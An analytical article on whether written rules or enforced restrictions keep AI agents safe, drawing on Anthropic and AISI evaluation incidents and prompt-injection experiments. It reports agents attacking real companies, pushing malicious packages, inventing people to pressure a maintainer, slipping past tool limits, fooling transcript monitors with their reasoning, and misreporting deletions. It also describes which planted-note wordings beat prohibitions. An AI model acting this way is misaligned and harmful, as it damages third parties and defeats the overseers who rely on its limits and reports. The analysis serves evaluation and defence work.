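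"Sandboxed" usually refers to something enforced, so the doubt is mostly about whether the sandbox is switched on. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional. In February 2026, the setting for where commands ran defaulted to "sandbox", but if the sandbox itself was off, commands ran directly on the user's machine. OpenClaw's documentation disclosed this, but someone who looked only at the setting would have wrongly concluded that commands were sandboxed. By May, the default had changed to "auto", and if a user explicitly chose "sandbox" without one running, the command failed with an error instead of running unprotected. OpenClaw also supplies an audit command that warns about mismatches such as a sandbox that is configured but not turned on.

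The table compares the terms across products, including the Anthropic and OpenAI agents from earlier sections.

| Term | Product | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | OpenClaw | Software, if the user turns it on |
| Sandbox | Claude Code | Software, off by default and only for shell commands |
| Sandbox | Codex | Software, though a reviewer can approve exceptions and full-access mode removes it |
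| Read-only folder | Claude Cowork | The virtual machine, for folders that the user shares this way |
| Plan Mode, "read-only" | Cursor, as Crane describes it | Apparently software, with a bug that a team member acknowledged |
| Planning-only mode | Replit | Unclear from the announcement |
| System prompt guardrails | OpenClaw | Nothing outside the model |
| Approval of commands | OpenClaw | Software and a person, off by default |
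| Destructive Guardrails | Cursor, as Crane quotes it | Unclear from the wording |
| Guardrails | Railway | Software, for two actions unrelated to deletion |

OpenClaw's documentation is the most explicit of these, and even sets out which complaints the project will normally reject. If planted text persuades the model to misbehave but doesn't get past a tool policy, a login or a sandbox, OpenClaw doesn't count that as a vulnerability. Users can therefore work out which limits the project vouches for.

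By default, OpenClaw lets commands run on the host without approval for a single trusted user, and calls this "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about convenience. Someone who installs it, leaves the settings alone and types "confirm before acting" therefore has only a written prohibition. The documentation makes this clear, but users may not read that far.

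## What happened when test prompts stated limits that the network did not enforce?

The written rules at Replit and PocketOS prohibited the agent from taking certain actions. In four security tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the prompt instead stated that the model had no internet access. Such a statement describes a restriction that someone else is supposed to have built, and does not itself prohibit or block anything. In these tests nobody had built the restriction properly, and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

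### Four tests with an open connection

All four were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products, to measure what the models could do.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth on 9 September:

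- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its intended target. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it within the hour. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.
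- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It took strangers' machines nearby for other contestants' targets and broke into one of them. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. A fault in Anthropic's harness defeated the abort command, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It also got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

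The first search had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The incidents comprise seven runs. The total of 141,006 counts every run in which a model might have been able to get online, whether or not it did, so dividing seven by that total wouldn't give a rate of misbehaviour.

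### A sentence in place of a check

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environments were open to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and lists precautions that either could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

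Anyone who reviewed the prompt would have read that the model had no internet access. That sentence showed what the designers intended, but it would have been the same whether the network was open or closed, so it was not evidence that access was blocked. To check that, someone had to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

An engineer who tried to load a web page from the agent's own machine would have found the direct connection in Opus 4.7's container but could easily have missed the other openings. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it internet access. The research model went through its target machines, which were online although the model's own machine was supposed to be cut off, and the early Opus 4.6 used the same route.

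The false sentence also gave the models a reason to misread what they saw. If a model is 99% confident that the sentence is true, the odds that a website it reaches is simulated start at 99 to 1. Two independent observations, each ten times likelier on the real internet, would make the odds about even, and a third would make the real internet about ten times likelier. The observations may not be independent, since a thorough simulation would include all of them. Still, the sentence explains a wrong first guess much better than it explains a mistake that lasted for most of Mythos 5's run of almost 1,900 actions.

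None of the four prompts named the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag, so a model that realised it was online had broken no written rule. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when the network is open, even though the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to phrase the limit as an instruction.

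### What made the models stop

To find out what had driven the models' behavior, Anthropic's researchers took the recorded runs, changed what the model had just read, and had it continue many times from that point. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Change to the recorded run | What the researchers measured | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Went on acting outside the sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
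| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the scope, just before the next action | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted against the company | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | Acted against the company | 69% | 0% |
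| Research model | Company details altered to look fake | Stopped within 10 actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | Stopped within 10 actions | 5.5% | 100% |

The first row is the most worrying. It covers the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The added signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line of output stating bluntly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of reruns.

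Mythos 5 could recognise real systems. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion at about 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so at 27% of its actions. But at the remaining 72%, it described the outputs as part of the simulation.

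The model's answers to questions also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed weak signs of unstated doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive on their own.

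Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so more proof made no difference, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of samples, but when asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either, and treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. A false belief in a simulation can therefore explain at most two of the four incidents. In the other two, the lack of a stated scope seems to matter more than the false statement about the network.

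In July, Anthropic thought that a written scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The reminders given to Mythos 5 only partly support this. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% after three turns. A rule in the opening prompt would have been hundreds of turns back by the time the package went online. However, the model would have read that rule before settling on a plan, whereas it received the reminders afterwards.

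When new instructions allowed the research model to end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that giving a model the option to quit is an easy precaution, though the early version of Opus 4.6 shows that someone has to test that option too.

A weakness of all these reruns is that the model continues from a record that already contains its own misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. Anthropic also used other models to grade the results and trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

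### A replication with a stated scope

Anthropic then built simulated exercises from scratch, this time with a stated scope, and the only solution lay outside that scope. A model acting as an automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the tested model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

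Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, which it is compared with Mythos 5, but the rates were lower for Sonnet 5 (12%) and the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). Chance may explain some of the smaller gaps. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the figures don't show each generation behaving better than the last.

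A second set of scenarios gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try, but it reports a higher rate, 70%, for Sonnet 4.6.

In every severely harmful run of the first exercise, the model had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right. The 82% rate may therefore be weak evidence of harm to real people. The auditor's pressure and the impossible task also push the rate above what a fixed test would give. But a model that is willing to attack systems it believes are simulated will also attack real ones whenever it mistakes them for simulations, which is roughly what Mythos 5 did on PyPI. The rate can't be extrapolated to ordinary use, but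 it is evidence of a propensity that Anthropic's earlier tests had missed.

### An open connection by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately opened its network so that agents could download tools and have what a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

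Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Counting runs is more informative than counting actions, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and material that later agents found and reused.

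AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The phrase does not specify what the agents believed the targets were, and in August AISI was not sure.

The prompts conveyed the tests' intended scope badly. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the scope. AISI also hadn't told agents to leave strangers on the internet alone or to avoid manipulating people. It explains that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training. In effect, AISI was relying on trained refusals to limit what agents did with an open connection. Some agents behaved the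 same way even with all the instructions they needed, so the errors in the prompts don't fully explain the behavior.

The institute points out that no agent escaped its sandbox, a virtual machine that separated the test from AISI's other systems. None tried to, so the incident doesn't show how well the sandbox would have contained an attempt.

AISI's researchers later rebuilt the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

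AISI deliberately left its network open, and its report mentions no false statement that the agents were offline. Mythos 5 still reasoned its way into treating real people as part of the exercise. The false statement in Anthropic's prompts may have encouraged that kind of reasoning, but it evidently can occur without one.

### From "operational failure" to misalignment

On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been misinformed and had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was somewhat optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. But it already faulted Mythos 5 for the lengths it went to.

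A month later, Anthropic named two alignment problems alongside the security failure: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew part of the July account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them. It now judged that biased reasoning and recklessness had contributed to the incidents, and was most concerned about Mythos 5.

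Reruns also made the research model's good behaviour look less reassuring. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would more likely than not have stopped within 130 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

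Some press coverage blurred the two kinds of failure. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, although Anthropic had described an open path. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still reported that the model had simply believed a false description, a claim Anthropic had just taken back.

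In the earlier notation, harm required both an attempt (*p*) and an open route (*q*), so it was wrong from the start to describe the incidents as "closer to" one failure than the other. Anthropic is probably right that none of them would have happened on a sealed network, but that is a finding about *q* and would hold whether the model was perfectly behaved or reckless. Likewise, nothing that Anthropic has learned about the model's reasoning makes the missing network check less of a lapse.

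The two findings also rest on different evidence. Anthropic needed configurations and connection logs to establish that the network was open, and transcripts and reruns to assess the models' conduct. The transcripts and reruns changed its view of that conduct within six weeks, while the facts about the network stayed the same. AISI (2026) separates the two questions in its October follow-up. It holds that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, and treats the failure of alignment as a further matter to investigate.

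Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. AISI has said it intends to work with METR on a review of its own case.

### Changes to models and monitors

Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause for the model's conduct, but it traced part of the problem to a choice it made in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. It released the version without these exercises, partly because staff found it much more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released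 model.

It also checked which of its monitors would have detected the incidents. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This supports the design of auto mode, whose classifier does not receive the agent's remarks. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because its instructions allow ordinary capture-the-flag work.

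Newer models get better results, but whether they have really improved is disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested. As with Siren, a simulated test can't easily separate the two explanations.

### Changes to the test environments

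Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search and first found signs of internet access. Before resuming them, it added a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model probes its environment aggressively or unexpectedly gets online. It moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It also reviewed recent internal runs and found several more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to an external compromise.

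AISI no longer grants internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff must justify it each time. AISI is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved within its scope. By early August it had also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

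In October, Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases from its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the model's own web-fetching tool

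Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and their effects minimal. Unlike the earlier cases, the last two kinds involved an actual restriction, which the model found a way past. An evaluator who had confirmed that the fetching tool had limits would still have been wrong to conclude that the model could not get around them.

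Three days later, Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to cut its evaluations off from the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents. This replaces trust in the model's conduct with a restriction, and it should prevent all four kinds of action against outside websites. It also makes tests of online work less realistic and may make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic had believed that the environments in the first four incidents were offline too, but never tested them, so each disconnected evaluation needs to be checked by trying to reach the internet from every machine and with every credential the agent can get hold of.

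## What does a test result show about a system with different constraints?

Safety tests rarely cover the exact system that people later make claims about. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its public products' safeguards, and Anthropic has decided to run its evaluations offline, although many of its customers' agents are online. Applying a result to a different set-up requires knowing which part of the risk the test measured.

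### Four versions of one risk

Let *p* be the probability that the agent attempts a deletion. The probability of a deletion is then *p* × *q* only if *q* is the share of the agent's actual attempts that get through.

Take some invented numbers for conversations in which a customer asks the support agent to erase her data. Without a rule, the agent attempts a deletion in 25% of them. With the line "Never delete customer records", it does so in 2%. The company also has a restriction with a small gap, which lets 1% of attempts through. The probability of a deletion in one such conversation is then:

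| | No restriction | Restriction that lets 1% through |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25% | 0.25% |
| Rule in the prompt | 2% | 0.02% |

A test of one version doesn't give the deletion rate for another unless the testers also know the factor that changed. If the company tests the version with both constraints in 1,000 conversations, it has an 82% chance of seeing no deletions. If the rule only halved the number of attempts, that chance would still be 29%, so seeing no deletions is weak evidence of how well the rule works.

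The company can learn more by testing the factors separately. To estimate *p*, it can connect the agent to a dummy database and count attempted deletions. With the rule in place, it should see about 20 in 1,000 conversations. To estimate *q*, an engineer can submit deletions directly.

AISI measured only attempts when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains, language models simulated the whole environment, so no action had real effects. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks, to measure "what the model attempts with no interventions". The results therefore don't show how many attacks would get past those classifiers if they were switched on.

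### When one fault affects both factors

Multiplying 2% by 1% assumes that the restriction works equally well wherever the agent attempts a deletion. Suppose that in 1% of conversations the harness loads an outdated configuration with neither the rule nor the restriction. The chance of a deletion is then 25% in those conversations and 0.02% in the rest. The average is 0.27%, more than 13 times the figure in the table.

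Separate tests wouldn't reveal this, even if they included the faulty conversations in the right proportion. They would show attempts in 2.23% of conversations and a restriction that lets through 1.99% of test requests, which multiply to only 0.044%. The true rate is six times higher because the agent is more likely to make an attempt where the restriction is missing. About 12% of its actual attempts get through, which gives 2.23% × 12% = 0.27%.

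The prompts and infrastructure of a real system can share a fault. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one misunderstanding caused both the open network and the false statement in the prompts that there was no internet access.

A difficult task can also raise both factors. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part in these discussions. An agent stuck on an impossible task has a reason to leave its sandbox and plenty of time to find a gap, so a value of *q* estimated from short, easy tasks would probably be too low for such an agent.

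Some constraints share a weakness because they depend on the same text. A forged note saying that the legal department has cleared all deletions could persuade the support agent to attempt a deletion and a model-based reviewer to approve it. The note has no effect on a read-only database account. Multiplying the constraints' failure rates is therefore safer when the restriction doesn't depend on anything an attacker can write.

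### How small rates accumulate

If each of *n* independent opportunities has a probability *r* of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. When *r* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 opportunities is 63%. Halving *r* lowers that chance only to 39%.

Even the version with both constraints, which has a 0.02% deletion rate, would not be safe enough for a busy company. A company with 10,000 of these conversations a month would average two deletions a month, with an 86% chance of at least one.

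Testers need many cases to observe rare misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of this size should turn up about five examples of something that happens once in 10,000 tasks. But the comparison between the two models doesn't give the rate itself, which a company would need to work out how many violations to expect.

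The formula also depends on failures being independent, which is often a poor assumption for restrictions. A 1% failure rate could mean that a model-based reviewer wrongly approves one attempt in a hundred, scattered over the month, so the company would lose about two records in a typical month. Or it could mean a 1% chance that someone set up the database account wrongly and every attempt succeeds. The company would then most likely lose nothing, but it would have a 1% chance of losing about 200 records a month until someone noticed.

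The average loss is two records a month in both cases, but the 86% applies only to the reviewer.

### One experiment, three failure rates

The first factor, *p*, is hard to generalise from one test to another. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, but both results may be correct because the situations differ.

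*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) shows how much a rate can vary even within one project. In the main experiment, an agent manages files and keeps notes in memory. One note says to preserve a project directory. Another, planted by an attacker, claims authority and orders a clean-up. Leong tested 50 wordings of the planted note on 29 models, which produced 14,294 valid trials.

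Before collecting the data, Leong decided to count only calls that named the protected directory, and by that rule the models failed in 1.21% of trials on average. But the planted notes named no directory, and the agents often chose to delete the protected directory's parent. The average failure rate rises to 12.9% if those calls are included, and to 20.2% if every call to the delete tool is counted, whatever its target.

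The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported only the 1.21%, and a corrected version from October reports all three. The 12.9% seems closest to what a company would care about, since deleting a folder normally deletes its contents. But Leong chose that rule after seeing the data, and the deletions were simulated.

The rates also depended on the attack's wording and on the system prompt. Leong crossed the two for five models, and the results for OpenAI's older model o4-mini are the clearest:

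| System prompt | One fixed attack | Ten new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not forbid deletion | 96% | 0% |
| Read-only role, forbids deletion | 40.5% | 0% |

Someone who tested only the fixed attack would conclude that the prohibition more than halves the failures but leaves many, while someone who tested only the new attacks would see no failures and no effect of the prohibition. Leong also changed the user's request along with the system prompt, so the prohibition may not account for the whole drop from 96% to 40.5%.

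In a larger test with a prohibition and 50 new attacks, 15 models deleted files in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, but GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 deletions and 12 models made none. In a follow-up, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 28.8% when the conversation ended with a tool's output and 5.2% when it ended with a message from the user. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano's rate was 50.8% when the tool's output came last and 68.4% when the user's message did. The two arrangements differed in other ways, so the type of message that came last may not be the cause.

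Several of Leong's zero results were weaker evidence than they seemed. All 500 of GPT-5.5's original trials in the larger test were technical errors that the software had recorded as cases without a deletion, though a repeat did find zero deletions in 500 trials. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made no forbidden deletions in the follow-up, but in one arrangement it also made none of the 50 deletions it was authorised to make, so its zero there may reflect a failure to use the tool at all rather than obedience to the prohibition.

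GPT-5.5 also ignored a planted note full of urgent commands in all 119 trials, but it carried out a calm request for the same deletion in 84% of 150 trials. A prohibition could fail completely when a note claimed a false exception to it. GPT-4.1-mini, told that its access was read-only, called the deletion tool in all 50 trials when a note claimed that its permissions had been temporarily raised. It never called the tool when the note only gave a reason for the deletion.

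### Unsafe answers and actual harm

Leong's agents also described their own actions unreliably. Two judge models read what the agents wrote after calls to delete the folder above the protected directory. In 62% of these cases, both judges found that the agent reported a deletion but said or implied that the protected directory was intact. A test that scores only text could therefore count a harmful run as a safe one.

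Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, measured text and harm separately. They wrote 600 attacks on agents, such as planted instructions and attempts to corrupt an agent's memory, and recorded three outcomes:

- **Unsafe answer:** the model reads a description of its tools but cannot use them, and a judge model decides whether its reply goes along with the attack.
- **Evidence in the record:** an audit searches the unsafe answers for something concrete, such as a disclosed secret or a commitment to a harmful action.
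- **Harm in a sandbox:** in a separate run, the model has working tools, and software checks whether the agent has made a harmful change to files, email, databases or other stores.

They tested five models with no added safety text and with three policies in the system prompt. Each row of the table covers 3,000 cases.

| Text added to the prompt | Unsafe answers | Evidence in the record | Harm in the sandbox |
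|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 16.8% | 4.1% |
| Short reminder before and after the user's content | 14.8% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| Layered policy | 9.1% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Long policy | 9.2% | 5.3% | 2.4% |

The layered policy reduced unsafe answers by 68% but cases of harm in the sandbox by only 39%, from 124 to 76. It produced far fewer unsafe answers than the short reminder but did no better in the sandbox. A developer who chose between the two based on the models' answers would expect a benefit that didn't appear in the sandbox.

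The audit partly explains the gap between unsafe answers and harm. With no added policy, attacks that tried to extract protected information produced 272 unsafe answers, but only 121 contained evidence of harm. Many of the others described the agent's policies or configuration in general terms without revealing anything protected. Attempts to corrupt the memory also produced 272 unsafe answers, of which 251 contained evidence of harm.

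Across all four conditions, the sandbox runs produced 347 cases of harm. In 291 of them, the same model had given a safe answer to the matching task under the same policy. Tian and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge missed 291 dangerous answers, because the model was called separately each time, with different prompts and tools.

Their counts suggest that the answers poorly predicted harm in individual cases. Harm occurred in 3.1% of cases with an unsafe answer and 2.9% with a safe one. The answers were more useful for comparing models, at least at the extremes. With no added policy, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rates of both unsafe answers (9.0%) and sandbox harm (0.5%), and Kimi K2.5 had the highest (44.2% and 11.3%).

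All the policies were prompt text, so even the sandbox column describes agents under prohibitions alone.

### No stray deletions in 1,350 trials

Leong also built a restriction and tested it on real files in a sandbox. Software outside the model lets a note into the agent's memory only if the note has a valid signature. Before a deletion, the software checks for a token that the agent never sees, which permits deletions only within a certain folder. In 1,350 trials with three models, no agent removed a file outside a token's scope.

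If the trials were a random sample of the attacks a deployed system would face, the same rule of thumb would put the rate of stray deletions below about 0.22% at 95% confidence, since none occurred in 1,350 trials. But Leong chose the scenarios, and most did not test the limit on scope. In 750 trials, the software rejected a forged, altered, replayed or unsigned note before any model received it. Another 300 contained legitimate requests, and in 150 the agent had no token.

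The agents made only 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's scope. Zero in 83 would give an upper bound of 3.5%, about 16 times higher. Leong points out that even this bound treats the attempts as independent, although they came from 16 planted texts and three models.

The software is fixed code that gives the same answer to the same request under the same conditions, so neither percentage is the right way to read the result. Leong therefore calls the experiment a test of functional correctness, meaning whether the code handles each kind of request as intended. Trying a new kind of request can reveal much more than repeating one request fifty times.

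For example, 34 of the 83 attempts used a link that sat inside the permitted folder but led outside it. An earlier version of the check examined only the text of the path and would have allowed all 34. The new version follows the link to its destination, and it denied them all. Without these cases, the earlier version would presumably have had a perfect record too, no matter how many trials Leong ran.

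To estimate an attack success rate, Leong would have needed attackers who see the results and change their approach. A second set of tests lists 473 attacks, but 440 never reached the software and were counted as failed attacks by default. One of the other 33 succeeded because the software accepted a note dated in the future. A success rate of one in 473 would be meaningless, but finding this real flaw was useful because Leong could fix it.

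The zero also applies only to deletions outside the permitted folder. When planted text contained an instruction to delete something inside that folder, the agent carried it out in 31 of 42 trials. The software followed its policy, which did not require it to determine whether the owner wanted the deletion.

### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

A test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident showed that agents' propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production harness and system prompt. This effect is larger than any written rule achieved in the experiments described earlier, so it is important to know what caused it.

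OpenAI makes the claim twice in its technical report, once about ChatGPT's harness and once about Codex's. In the Codex passage, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and explains that the comparison was with the lighter, generic system prompts it uses to evaluate research models. Neither passage gives the two rates or the number of runs, and the word "can" suggests that the reduction was not always that large.

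The comparison changed the harness and the system prompt together. Suppose the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%. The prompt might have caused the whole drop, each part might have reduced the rate tenfold, or neither might have much effect without the other. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would have to test the two missing combinations: the production harness with a generic prompt, and a generic harness with the production prompt. Siren's test of six written rules is easier to interpret because only the prompt changed.

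A harness can restrict an agent by offering fewer tools, requiring approval for some actions or ending a run sooner. OpenAI had let some agents in the ExploitGym runs reason far more than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board. If the production harness also limited reasoning, some of the reduction could have come from giving the agents less time to look for a way out. In that case, a company that copied only the system prompt would not get that part of the reduction.

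OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with competing models on computer tasks using one generic harness, without auto-review and other protections that OpenAI's customers normally have. Using the same harness makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the models, but the results don't measure how the finished products perform.

A relative reduction also leaves the remaining risk unknown. A hundredfold drop applied to Sol's 48% violation rate in OpenAI's later test would leave 0.48%, or about five violations in 1,000 runs. Lee and Lee cite the hundredfold figure and comment that "such controls lower a rate".

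Models may also behave differently in tests and in real use even when the safeguards are the same. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations.

Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The worry with Siren was that models might look safer because they suspected a test. Hsu and Arnesen found that some models look less safe, especially those that often misjudge what a test is about, so a company can't correct for both effects with one standard adjustment.

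### Replaying the attack past a reviewer

OpenAI also ran auto-review, Codex's model-based reviewer, on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is evidence about *q*, because the reviewer acts only after the agent has chosen an action.

The chance of stopping an attack depends on how many dangerous actions the attack needs and how many tries the agent gets, as well as on the share of dangerous actions flagged. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions, each independently of the others. If an attack needs three such actions in a row and the agent gives up when one is blocked, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. If one action is enough and the agent can try 20 variations, the attack succeeds 88% of the time.

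The agents in the incident were closer to the persistent kind, since OpenAI found that they rarely gave up on a task. A recording can't show how they would have reacted to a block. In Codex, the enforced limit on repeated denials would have reduced the number of attempts, and an early block might have prevented everything that followed.

If the replay showed the reviewer every action, the result could be better than auto-review would have achieved in normal use. Many of the agents' early steps used access they already had, so auto-review in Codex would probably not have examined them.

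OpenAI similarly estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Whether the alert would have prevented the breach depends on how staff would have responded. When a different monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, staff allowed the test run to continue.

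## Should a safety claim ever rest on instructions?

Many security specialists would answer no, and would want the support agent's company not to base its claims about deletions on version A's written rule. Some AI developers put more weight on how a model behaves, and expect that weight to grow. The two groups disagree partly about how strong a guarantee a safety claim requires.

### The case for "no"

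The argument has three premises:

1. A model follows text without any guarantee that it will.
2. Attackers can supply some of that text.
3. A guarantee needs a check outside the model.

If all three are true, no instruction can support the claim that an agent cannot delete records.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), by a researcher at IBM, supports the first premise partly with failures that involve no attacker. It cites an experiment in which agents ran into simulated faults such as a missing file. The agent did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls, in 64.7% of those runs, and in more than half of the dangerous runs it never told the user. The experiment measured recklessness more than disobedience, but a written rule has to work in runs like these too.

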